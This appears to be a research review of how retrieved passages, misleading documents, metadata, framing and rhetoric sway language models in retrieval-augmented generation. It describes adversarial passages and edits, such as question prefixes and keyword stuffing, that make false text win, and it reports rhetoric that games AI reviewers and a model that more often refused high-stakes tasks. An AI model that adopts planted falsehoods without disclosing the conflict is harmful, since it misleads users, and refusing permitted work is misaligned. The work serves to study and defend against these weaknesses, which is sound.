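Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested how often retrieved text makes a model abandon a correct answer. She used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Without any passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. She then gave the models three passages per question and measured the "parametric override rate", the share of a model's correct answers that became wrong. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama wrote the false ones, with instructions to sound confident and encyclopedic.

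| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three true | 0.378 | 0.417 |
| Two true, one false | 0.419 | 0.479 |
| One true, two false | 0.459 | 0.583 |
| Three false | 0.568 | 0.563 |

The first row makes the others harder to interpret. GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers even when every passage came straight from Wikipedia. It lost 42 when all three passages were false, so the false text accounts for a difference of only 14 questions. Nobody had checked that the Wikipedia passages contained the answer. A keyword search chose them, and software cut each one to its first few sentences.

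The study's confidence scores suggest what happened in those 28 cases. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of wrong answers from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). GPT-4o's wrong answers scored on average 1.61 points higher with three false passages than with three true ones. Since the scale ends at 2, the wrong answers given with true passages averaged at most 0.39, so most of them must have been hedged, perhaps because the passages didn't address the question. With false passages, the model more often stated the false claim outright. For example, it said the human brain has 97 billion neurons when it had earlier said 86 billion. An override rate counts both kinds of answer equally, though a hedged answer does far less harm.

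Both of those models are now old. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took psychology, economics and health questions from a difficult multiple-choice exam for language models and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a document supporting the most plausible wrong answer. The tested models then received each question with its document and gave a short justification and an answer.

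Most answers followed the false document. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept the correct answer more often than the other three models. The models also kept the correct answer more often on FaithEval, an older test whose passages contradict common sense. Only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict, and those responses were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the contradiction more often in their reasoning, which users may never see, than in the justification they gave.

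Luo and colleagues then put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet or updating a personal blog. The models nearly always pointed out the false claim in the least plausible documents, but did so about a quarter of the time in the most plausible ones. It is rational to treat a credible document as stronger evidence than an absurd one, but this pattern gives users the least warning about the errors they are least likely to notice themselves. The plausibility ratings came from the tested models rather than from experts, so they may not match what a doctor or an economist would find convincing.

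*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* covers the related case where the passages contradict each other and training knowledge can help decide between them. It tested seven models on 5,781 examples. When some passages were misinformation, GPT-5 answered correctly in 61.5% of cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 54.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.6% and Llama 3.1 8B in 27.5%. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it also wrote some of the false evidence. The models did worse when the conflict was in a chain of reasoning, where the best score was 44.3%.

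One cause was a bias towards the first passage. The study estimated each passage's influence from how much its presence raised the probability of the model's response. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first passage had 69% of the influence in questions where different people or things shared a name, even though these questions came with about three passages on average. A passage's position in search results is weak evidence of whether it is true. The researchers also computed the model's internal activations for each passage alone, then pushed its activations towards their average while it answered. This raised accuracy from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation, and from 19.5% to 38.7% on conflicts between older and newer facts. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outside developers can use it only on models with public parameters, which excludes GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

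### Faithfulness or correctness

These studies differ on which behaviour counts as a failure. Longpre and colleagues write that a model should ideally prefer the substitute answer, because the passage supports it. Li and colleagues define a good model as one that accepts new evidence even when it contradicts strong memories. Yigit-Sert counts the same behaviour as an error when the memory was correct. A model that always followed its passages would score almost perfectly in the first two studies and very badly in the third.

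Following the supplied text has several advantages. An employee who asks about parental leave wants the company's own policy, not what the model learned about typical policies. The passage may also be more recent than the model's training data. An answer that follows the passage is easier to check too, because the user can open the source, while nobody can look up where a model's training knowledge came from.

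However, a response can be faithful to its sources and still be false. The study of conflicting passages also measured the share of claims in each response that the supplied text supported. On misinformation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on this measure, at 89.9%, but had the second-lowest accuracy of the seven models. Most of its claims were supported by a passage, but that passage was often false. If a patient asks about a safe dose and the leaflet has a misplaced decimal point, the model should flag the dose as doubtful.

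Part of the dispute is about what the user is asking. If the user asks what a leaflet recommends, the answer is whatever the leaflet says, even if the model learned a different dose in training. The log-odds standard applies when the user asks how much they can safely take, because that question is about the world rather than the leaflet. Experiments often supply a document and a question without explaining how they relate, so some of the models that followed false documents may have treated the question as one about the text.

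Luo and colleagues propose that models should disclose the conflict, whichever answer they choose. A model could report the leaflet's dose and add that it differs from the usual recommendation. This serves both kinds of user, and it still helps when the model's knowledge is out of date, because the reader learns there is something to check. In their tests, GPT-5.4 came closest to this behaviour, usually doing the task and correcting the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused when the stakes were high.

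Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that systems should tell users about conflicting answers, but found it hard to train a program to recognise them. They used passages with swapped names to train one to decline questions whose passages conflicted. It decided correctly in 98.6% of cases of that kind, but in only 13.6% of cases where the question was ambiguous and had several valid answers. Guessing would have given 50%. Current models read far better, but those tested by Luo and colleagues still occasionally reported a conflict when the documents supplied were correct.

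## Does a passage win by its evidence, its wording or its match to the question?

When two passages disagree and the model has little stored knowledge of the subject, its answer depends on the passages. Wan and colleagues first tested this on models from 2023 and found that the answer tended to follow the passage that matched the question more closely. Scientific references and a neutral tone made little difference. Other researchers have since extended and criticised the experiment.

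### Pairs of web paragraphs

Wan and colleagues built ConflictingQA, a collection of questions on which real websites disagree, along with paragraphs from those sites. GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions on topics from pharmacology to folklore, such as "Do older people need less sleep?" Another model turned each question into statements for both sides ("Aspartame is safe", "Aspartame is harmful"), and the researchers took the top 20 Google results for each side. Two language models labelled the stance of every page, and the researchers kept only the pages where the labels matched. They also gave the model under test each paragraph on its own, and dropped the paragraph if the model's answer differed from the label. For LLaMA-2 Chat, a Meta model from 2023, this left 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs averaging 365 words.

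In each trial, the model received one Yes paragraph and one No paragraph and had to answer with a single word. The win rate of a Yes paragraph p on a question q is

WR(p, q) = average over opposing paragraphs p′ of 1[ f(p, p′, q) = yes ]

Here f is the model's answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The win rate of a No paragraph is calculated the same way. Wan and colleagues ran every pair in both orders because the order affects models' answers. They kept only paragraphs with at least five opponents.

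For example, the contrary chamomile passage has four opponents, so it goes through eight comparisons. If the model answers "no" in three of them, the passage has a win rate of 37.5%. The win rate treats the four opponents as separate, although they all describe the same study. It also ignores margins, so a passage that barely beats every opponent scores 100%. Asking the model to rate each passage's credibility would have been simpler, but its ratings were only weakly related to which passages won.

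### What the winning paragraphs had in common

Wan and colleagues tested whether six properties of a text correlated with its win rate in five models: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant. Readability, calculated from word and sentence length, did not correlate with win rate in any model, and neither did the number of different words. Positive sentiment and perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to a language model) had small effects that varied between models.

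Similarity between the embeddings of the question and the paragraph correlated strongly with winning in every model except GPT-4. The length of the longest run of words they shared had a weaker positive correlation. GPT-4 may not be a real exception, because its result is based on only 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models.

A correlation between a passage's similarity to the question and its influence on the answer may be reasonable, because a similar passage can also be better evidence. For example, a paragraph that reports a trial of chamomile tea is both closer to a question about chamomile and better evidence than a paragraph about sleep in general. But dense retrievers also rank passages by similarity, so a close match can help a passage twice, first in the search results and then in the answer. Testing whether the match itself matters requires changing it while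 keeping the evidence the same.

### Ten edits

Wan and colleagues did this by editing the Yes paragraphs. Claude Instant made eight of the edits, and the other two added fixed text. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a paragraph, which should affect neither its style nor its relevance. The last column of the table gives the number of words in the longest phrase that the edited paragraph shared with the question.

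| Edit | Aim | What changed | Shared phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question prefix | Match | New opening: "The following text is about the question:", then the question | 6.89 |
| Relevance rewrite | Match | More of the question's keywords, and emphasis on sentences that answer it | 5.08 |
| Single sentence | Match | One new sentence that makes the stance obvious | 3.64 |
| Keyword stuffing | Match | New sentences with related keywords | 2.47 |
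| More information | Style | Six new sentences on the topic that do not bear on the question | 2.46 |
| Contact details | Style | Name and phone number of an invented author | 2.41 |
| Scientific references | Style | References to scientific sources | 2.38 |
| Confidence | Style | Extremely confident, unambiguous sentences | 2.17 |
| Objective tone | Style | More neutral wording | 2.15 |
| Technical language | Style | More technical wording | 1.97 |

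Editing a passage to better match the question significantly raised its win rate compared with the control, while editing its style tended to have no effect or lower it. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people use to judge credibility.

The prefix is the best evidence that models rely too much on relevance, because it contains no fact about the subject and so, by the log-odds standard, should leave the answer unchanged. Some of the other edits meant to improve a paragraph's match to the question also changed how it presented the answer. The single sentence states the answer outright, and the relevance rewrite draws attention to sentences that answer the question, so these paragraphs may have won because their stance was clearer.

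The results for style are less clearly a failure. The six sentences of extra information were irrelevant by design, and a good reader would ignore them too. The prompt for adding references supplied no sources and told Claude to leave the content alone, so Claude had to recall references or make them up. A model was arguably right to give those references no weight.

The objective rewrites sometimes changed the claim as well. In one paragraph about landlines, "probably more secure than a cell phone" became "may offer more secure communication". A paragraph with a weaker claim should win less often. The rewrites for tone, confidence and technical language also shared the shortest phrases with the question, which could explain some of their losses.

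### Ignoring style is not the same as resisting it

Despite these results, a sensational or boastful page might still sway a model. The edits covered only a few kinds of wording, and none claimed that millions of people agree. The model also answered in a single word, so tone could not affect how firmly it stated a conclusion or which details it repeated.

References, a description of methods and a careful tone are imperfect signs of good evidence, but a reader who can't check the facts has little else to go on. Although a model that ignores these signs won't be fooled by fake references, it also can't use real ones to judge a passage.

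In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take account of real differences in the quality of evidence. They took 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose volunteer experts combine the results of medical studies and grade how certain those results are. For each question, 24 models received the abstracts or full texts of the studies behind the experts' conclusion and chose one of five answers: the treatment made the outcome higher, lower or no different, its effect was uncertain, or there was too little data.

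DeepSeek V3 agreed with the experts on 62.4% of questions and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. The models did worst when the experts had called the effect uncertain, and often chose a more definite answer. Accuracy also fell as the experts' grade of the evidence fell. These weaknesses remained when a longer prompt told the models to summarise each study's design and participants and to grade its evidence.

DeepSeek V3 gave the same answer as the review 92.5% of the time when every study on its own supported that answer, but only 41.2% of the time when none did. In the second group, the experts had overruled the studies' apparent findings, which is often the hardest part of a review. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study supported and may have misread some of them.

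### Dates, sources and page design

ConflictingQA leaves out the web addresses and dates that a person would use to choose between two websites. Wan and colleagues also told the models to use only the information in the text, because they wanted to measure the effect of the evidence rather than the models' existing opinions. But this instruction discourages a model from using its knowledge of the subject, and most users of a search assistant would not add it.

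The test also restricted the model to a one-word answer, which forced it to choose between the two paragraphs even though some questions have no single answer. On whether coral snakes live in Africa, one paragraph covers the Old World species, which do, and the other describes coral snakes in the southern United States. On whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics, one paragraph is about erythritol and the other about xylitol. A good answer to either question would explain the difference.

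Chiang and Lee (2024) restored some of the missing information in *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*. They used ConflictingQA and a set of 125 questions about things that do not exist, which the models could not answer from prior knowledge. One question asked whether the "PantheraX genome project" had edited leopards' genes to prevent a disease. GPT-4 wrote a document for each side. The researchers labelled the two documents differently, recorded the model's answer, then swapped the labels and asked again.

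For three of the ten models tested, the table gives the percentage of invented questions that the model answered with "No". An answer counted only if the model gave it with the documents in both orders. In the date test, the prompt also included the current date, which was in April 2024.

| Label on the No document | Label on the Yes document | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
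| 2024 | 2020 | 92.8 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2020 | 2024 | 20.0 | 82.4 | 54.4 |
| Wikipedia | WordPress | 80.0 | 99.2 | 91.2 |
| WordPress | Wikipedia | 78.4 | 97.6 | 92.0 |

Dates had a large effect on most models. Without the current date in the prompt, the gap for GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 73 points to 34, and the gap for Haiku disappeared. Favouring the newer page makes sense for a question about whether a project has succeeded, because a "no" from 2020 and a "yes" from 2024 can both be true. It makes less sense for a question about whether chamomile tea works, where a careful trial from 2020 may be better evidence than a poor one from 2024. A publisher can also change the date on a page without changing its content.

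Chiang and Lee found that swapping Wikipedia and WordPress, which mostly hosts personal blogs, as the sources had no significant effect on the models' answers. Results were similar for CNN and NaturalNews, a site known for fake news. Yet when asked directly, the models identified Wikipedia as more trustworthy than WordPress, and most models mentioned the sources when they explained their answers. Later experiments with 13 models did find preferences for some kinds of source over others.

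Many answers can also change even when the average effect is small. When the No document had a Wikipedia address and the Yes document a WordPress one, Llama 3 8B answered "No" to 62.4% of the questions. With the addresses swapped, it did so for 56.8%. But its answer changed on 41.6% of questions, including cases where it became inconsistent between the two document orders. So the addresses affected many answers without reliably pushing them towards the better source. An edit in ConflictingQA with no average effect could likewise have helped some paragraphs and harmed others.

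Chiang and Lee also tested page design by giving models screenshots of two pages, one in plain HTML and the other in a professional template. Haiku answered "No" 79.2% of the time when the page supporting "No" had the professional template, and 10.4% of the time when the page supporting "Yes" had it. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 68.8% and 26.4%. GPT-4o showed no such preference.

Haiku's explanations never mentioned the design. Haiku sometimes misunderstood the plain page, attributed a sentence to the wrong page or altered a sentence so that it supported the other side. The effect may therefore come from poor reading of plain screenshots rather than trust in attractive ones. When Haiku also received the text of both pages, its gap fell from 69 points to 26.

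*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of dates and reliability more recently, with a more artificial task. Seven small open models, including four versions of Qwen3 from 2025, received a series of risk readings that pointed to one forecast and a written summary that pointed to the opposite one. The models followed the more recent source more consistently than they followed signs of reliability, such as a note that the observations behind a summary were incomplete or corrupted. This resembles the contrast between dates and sources, although a warning about corrupted data is a much plainer signal than the name of a website.

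### Arguments on controversial issues

Another criticism of ConflictingQA is that many of its questions aren't neutral. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, cite "Is Evolution a proven theory?" and "Does yoga help increase height?" as examples. Language models tend to agree with views that a prompt implies, so the question itself could influence which passage wins.

This criticism applies more to the win rates than to the effects of most edits, because the question stayed the same before and after each edit and any fixed influence should largely cancel out. The prefix is an exception because it repeats the question, and Wan and colleagues added it only to Yes paragraphs. If repeating a leading question makes a model more likely to answer "yes", some of the prefix's success came from the repetition rather than from relevance. Adding the prefix to No paragraphs would have tested this.

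Triedman and Shmatikov built their benchmark, MillStone, from 107 debates on *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s ProCon website, such as whether the United States should keep the penny. They rewrote each question as a choice between two stated positions, in six versions that varied the wording and order. Each model answered first without arguments and then with human-written arguments, which were all on one side, split three to one, or equally divided. Five models were tested on every issue, and four more on the ten issues where those five disagreed most.

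The benchmark's "open-mindedness" score combines the changes on each issue:

score = (100 / 9) × Σ w × |p − p₀| × flip

Here p₀ is the share of "pro" answers without arguments, and p is the share with a given set of arguments. Flip is 1 if the most common answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w is 3 for equally divided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one split and 1 for one-sided arguments. For example, if three "con" arguments and one "pro" argument lower the "pro" share from 0.67 to 0.14, this adds (100 / 9) × 2 × 0.53, or 11.8 points. A model's score is the average over all issues.

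Scores on the full set ranged from 5.19 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.14 for Claude Opus 4. On the ten most disputed issues, the median was 7.60 and Grok 3 scored highest, at 10.58. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but these scores are less low than they look, because a model that always began with "pro", followed the side with more arguments and kept its view when the sides were equal would score only 33. The score also gives the most weight to a flip under equally divided arguments, which is odd by the log-odds standard because evenly matched evidence should not change an answer.

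When Llama 3.1 405B received only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When one argument in favour was added, it opposed the law 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single contrary argument shifted answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time when given no arguments, but never refused when given any, even if they were equally divided.

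Arguments did not always shift a model in the intended direction. When given only arguments against a TikTok ban, Llama 3.1 8B supported the ban 12.2% more than it had without them. Similar arguments were effective across most models, with a median correlation of 0.72 within a model family and 0.51 between families. Some shared feature of the arguments must be responsible, but MillStone cannot identify it because the arguments differ in both content and wording, and because Triedman and Shmatikov chose issues on which no answer is objectively right.

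### Evidence from newer models

No published experiment appears to have repeated the ten edits or the page-design test on models from 2025 or 2026 and measured which side won. But the finding that supplied arguments move a model's answers extends to models released in 2025, since MillStone included Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. So does the finding that models make weak use of evidence quality, since Polzak and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Qwen3.

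Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, came closest to repeating the original study. He expanded its design from pairs of documents to groups of about nine, with 1,635 questions, and tested four models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With all the documents in the context, the models' answers matched the majority of documents on 68% to 73% of questions. Language models had graded each document as strong, medium or weak, based on signs such as citations and expert testimony, and rated three-quarters of them weak. Naphade considered the grades too subjective to use in the experiments, so his results do not show whether a strong document could outweigh several weak ones.

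Some evidence from current commercial systems suggests that matching the question matters, but it covers citations rather than answers. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examines which pages ChatGPT and Gemini cite. Pages whose titles matched users' questions one standard deviation better had 13.5% more citations. Websites with more authority had more of their pages cited, but not more citations per page.

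*Predicting What Answer Engines Cite* (2026) describes a similar result from Bajemon and Rochet's study of ten current answer engines. Scores based on a page's content, without the query, predicted citations only weakly. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) uses edits much like those in ConflictingQA, including making the tone authoritative and adding references, but also measures citation ranking.

Citations are an imperfect substitute for win rates. A system can cite a page while contradicting it, or cite both sides without adopting either. Because it can cite only pages that its search step found, a better title may also increase a page's citations by raising its search ranking, without making the model more likely to adopt the page's claims.

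## Can the model take the facts from a passage and leave the framing behind?

Current evidence suggests that models can do this only partly. When researchers keep the facts of a text the same but change what it emphasises, language models often reach a different conclusion. Livelier or more elaborate wording has much less effect. Most of this evidence comes from studies that did not involve retrieval. Two studies of ideological text in RAG measured how closely answers resemble the retrieved passages, but an answer can resemble a passage without adopting its point of view.

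### The same facts in a different frame

The test for separation is simple to state. Take a question q and a passage p, and write a second passage p′ that makes the same factual claims in a different frame. If the model uses only the facts, then

answer(q, p) = answer(q, p′)

For example, "fell asleep nine minutes sooner" in the plain chamomile passage could become "fell asleep a mere nine minutes sooner". By the log-odds standard, both versions provide the same evidence about the tea. If an assistant answers "yes, slightly" from the first version and "not really" from the second, the word "mere" has changed its answer.

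Models also change some answers when a rewrite alters only the vocabulary, so the test needs a neutral paraphrase p″ as a control:

framing effect = share of answers that change with p′ − share that change with p″

A one-word answer shows only whether the framing changed the model's conclusion. A longer answer can reach the same conclusion and still repeat a word like "remarkable" from the passage or be mostly about the benefits, so a full test would also score the wording.

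Writing p′ is the difficult part. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 8B to restate about 192,000 factual claims in five frames without changing what they assert. One claim was that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas. The emotional version calls Texas the birthplace of "the legendary blues guitarist", which leaves out Dallas and adds his profession. The authoritative version adds a source, "a widely recognized authority on historical figures". A second language model rejected about 8% of the rewrites for changing the claim, but these two are among the published examples.

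Tone can also be evidence about a source's reliability. Advertisers gush more often than careful researchers do, so a reader may reasonably trust a gushing report less. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the tone, so it reveals nothing about the source, but the model lacks that information. Changes in stated certainty are a separate problem because a hedge is part of the claim.

### Ideological text about COVID-19 treatments

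For *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (2026), Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues built a search collection from about 1,100 academic articles on COVID-19. Roughly a tenth promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin. The rest came from a database run by the US National Institutes of Health.

The researchers used lexical multidimensional analysis, which identifies words that tend to occur together, to find the ideologies in this collection. They first listed the keywords for each group of articles, meaning words that were unusually common compared with the other group, and then the words that often appeared within four words of those keywords. Near "patients", for instance, the articles on disputed treatments tended to have "early", "hospitalized" and "mortality", while the others had "antibodies",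 "efficacy" and "safety".

They kept the 500 strongest word pairs from each group and recorded which pairs each article contained. Factor analysis, a statistical method, then identified sets of pairs that tended to appear in the same articles. Each "dimension" it produced has two poles, and articles that use the pairs of one pole usually lack those of the other. An expert then read the articles with the most extreme scores and named the poles. Salari and colleagues used three dimensions and took the five most typical articles from each of the six poles.

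Four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B) answered questions on topics from these articles, with and without passages. The search covered only the side that matched the question, so the models never received passages from both sides. When passages were supplied, a "regular" prompt told the models to use only those passages. An "enhanced" prompt described the ideology, listed its typical vocabulary and told the models to reflect it.

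The researchers joined all of a model's answers for one pole into a single text and measured its cosine similarity to that pole's articles, once with embeddings and once with weighted word counts. The table gives the embedding results, averaged over the four models.

| Pole | Regular prompt, no passages | Regular prompt, passages | Enhanced prompt, no passages | Enhanced prompt, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
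| Disputed treatments | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Broad focus (mental health) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Research ethics | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Comparative treatment analysis | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Statistical rigour | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Dissemination of science | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

With the regular prompt, passages raised the average similarity for five of the six poles. Salari and colleagues conclude that the models align with the ideology of the retrieved text. They also conclude that the enhanced prompt strengthens this effect, but similarity with passages rose by only about 0.01 under that prompt. The average gain from passages grew from about 0.05 to 0.10 mostly because similarity without passages fell.

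### Similar vocabulary or adopted opinion?

A model told to answer only from the supplied text will reuse much of that text's vocabulary, whether or not the answer endorses the claims. An answer such as "These authors claim that hydroxychloroquine reduced deaths, but their study does not establish it" would share most of its important words with the article it criticises. Embeddings don't reliably distinguish endorsement from criticism either, since they often place a claim close to its denial.

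Some of the poles also resemble topics more than opinions. The articles in the "broad focus" pole discuss the pandemic's effects on mental health, so an answer that resembles them may simply be relevant. The poles differ in their factual claims too, so if a model came to favour hydroxychloroquine after reading that it lowered mortality, the cause could be that claim rather than its framing.

A model's stated opinion can move towards that of a set of articles while its embedding similarity to them falls. In one published pair of answers, both generated without passages, Gemini said under the regular prompt that hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin is not an effective treatment, and cited randomised trials. Under the enhanced prompt, it said the combination "can be an effective treatment option". Between these two conditions, Gemini's embedding similarity to the disputed-treatment articles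 fell from 0.81 to 0.75. It also fell for the other two poles whose articles favour the drugs. This is only one pair of answers, so it can't represent the whole set.

Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, repeated the experiment at five sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, then at temperature T it chooses that token with probability

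P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature makes the model pick its top-scoring token nearly every time, and a higher one makes it pick other tokens more often. Answers generated with passages resembled the reference articles more than answers generated without them at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. Similarity was usually lowest at 0.1. With passages, similarity peaked at 0.5 for the enhanced prompt and kept rising up to 0.9 for the regular prompt.

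The choice of prompt mattered much more than temperature. Its effect size, a measure of how much of the variation it explains, was 0.57 to 0.70, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 for temperature. Answer length may have contributed to the difference between answers with and without passages. With the enhanced prompt, answers averaged about 260 to 270 tokens with passages and 150 without, and longer answers have more room for the reference articles' vocabulary.

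The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini the description of each ideology and told it to stay neutral. Similarity fell, most when measured by word counts and least when measured by embeddings. The model may have avoided each ideology's typical vocabulary while still discussing the same subjects, but the scores don't measure whether its conclusions became more neutral. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may not be enough to measure ideological alignment and that people may need to judge the answers.

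### Stereotypes in retrieved sentences

Questions with discrete answers avoid this ambiguity. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) uses questions that a model can't answer from the facts it receives. In one, a board meeting starts late because a man and a woman were late, and the model should answer "unknown" when asked which of them was the secretary.

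The search collection held 64,142 single sentences from datasets on gender, age, race and religion. Each stereotype, such as "women don't know how to drive", had a counterpart with the groups reversed. The researchers could therefore let a model retrieve ten sentences from the stereotypes alone, from their counterparts alone, or from the full set. They measured bias in the answers as

bias = 100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / number of questions

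Retrieving stereotypes raised this score on gender questions in all 16 models. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 72B scored −0.5 without retrieval, 12.2 with stereotypes and 0.8 with the reversed sentences. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 2.1, 9.7 and 4.8 in the same three conditions. A model that looks unbiased on its own can therefore give biased answers when it retrieves from a biased collection.

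These sentences make claims about groups, so they contain more than framing. But none gives information about the two people in the question, so a model using only the relevant facts would have answered "unknown" whichever sentences it received. The models seem to have used the general attitude of the context in place of the missing facts. When the question itself stated who did what, the retrieved sentences had much less effect on average, although GPT-3.5's score still moved from −9.3 to 7.1 on a similar scale.

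Retrieving three sentences was enough to raise bias sharply, but retrieving more than five did not raise it steadily. The share of slanted sentences predicted bias poorly. BM25 retrieved a lower share of stereotypes from the full set than either dense retriever, yet it produced the highest bias in several models.

Separating facts from attitude before the passages reached the model helped. When GPT-3.5 first wrote a neutral summary of the retrieved sentences, the bias score fell from 14.5 to 6.4 with GPT-3.5 as the answering model, and it also fell for the three Qwen models tested. A two-stage prompt telling the answering model to ignore stereotypes was less reliable. It removed the bias in GPT-3.5 but raised the score of Qwen2.5 14B Instruct from 4.6 to 16.8.

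### Reframed decisions outside retrieval

Experiments without a search step test this more directly, because researchers can rewrite one text and keep everything else fixed. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models choices between two options in moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal duties. They reframed each choice in three ways. Value framing retells the situation to appeal to different values. Time framing stresses the near or distant consequences of each option. Vivid framing describes an option more concretely, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

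They also included a neutral paraphrase as a control. The table shows the average percentage of decisions that changed, with the paraphrase figure in brackets.

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vivid | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Vivid framing reversed up to a sixth of decisions, but the control, a neutral paraphrase, reversed at least as many, so those reversals are not evidence that vividness itself had an effect. Value framing had a clear effect, changing decisions 15 to 26 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Hwang and colleagues report the same patterns in larger and closed models.

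However, some of the value framing changes the substance of a case as well as its presentation. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a moderator's decision depends largely on whether the idea is harmful or merely contested. The researchers also wrote the value framing to favour whichever option the model had first rejected, so the rates show how often deliberate slanting succeeds. Ordinary differences between writers would probably have less effect.

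Telling the models to evaluate the options objectively did not help. Hwang and colleagues found that the overall share of changed decisions rose from 22–32% to 51–53% across all three models. Choosing at random between two options would change about half of the decisions, so the instruction may have made the choices erratic rather than more sensitive to framing.

### Rewritten papers and AI reviewers

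Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested much newer models, again without retrieval. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each of 120 machine-learning conference submissions along six dimensions, once in each direction. For example, the rewrites presented a paper's novelty more assertively or more cautiously, or made its language more complex or simpler. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then reviewed the originals and the rewrites.

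A paper that gets an unusually high or low score in one review tends to get a more moderate score in the next. After a rewrite that stressed their evidence, papers that a reviewer had first scored between 1 and 3 out of 10 rose by an average of 1.05 points, while those first scored between 8 and 10 fell by 0.19. Comparing two opposite rewrites of the same paper removes much of this drift.

How strongly a paper emphasised its reported results made the largest difference. Stressing favourable comparisons raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Scores differed by 0.54 points between assertive and cautious claims of novelty, by 0.43 between broad and narrow descriptions of scope, and by only 0.01 between complex and simple language. Emphasis on evidence changed the chance of scoring at least 6, roughly a weak acceptance, by 13 percentage points.

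These effects were larger in the reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution than in their scores for presentation, so the reviewers appear to have treated a change of emphasis as a change in scientific merit. Part of this could be legitimate, since a lower score could be correct if a cautious rewrite claimed a smaller contribution. The rewriting models were told to preserve the paper's scientific meaning, but they could reorganise the whole paper, and automatic checks covered only elements such as citations, labels and code.

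A stricter review prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. It lowered the rewritten papers' average score by 1.36 points but did not make reviews consistently less sensitive to rhetoric. For emphasis on evidence, the average difference between opposite rewrites grew from 0.46 to 0.72. Li and colleagues found that the reviewers varied considerably, so the averages don't describe every model. GPT-5.5's scores, for example, moved less than GPT-5 mini's. Most combinations had only one review per paper, which makes individual score changes noisy.

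### The framing of the question

The user's wording can have a similar effect even when the evidence stays the same. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) wrote many versions of questions about the same legal, financial and medical cases in *Framing QA*. In one case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed. The correct category is "courts", but a slanted version of the question might be "Is this a consumer question?"

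On neutral multiple-choice questions, nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters averaged between 55% and 62%. They scored between 70% and 90% when the wording favoured the correct answer, and between 48% and 62% when it favoured a wrong one. The higher scores with helpful wording are also a framing effect, because the wording added no facts about the case.

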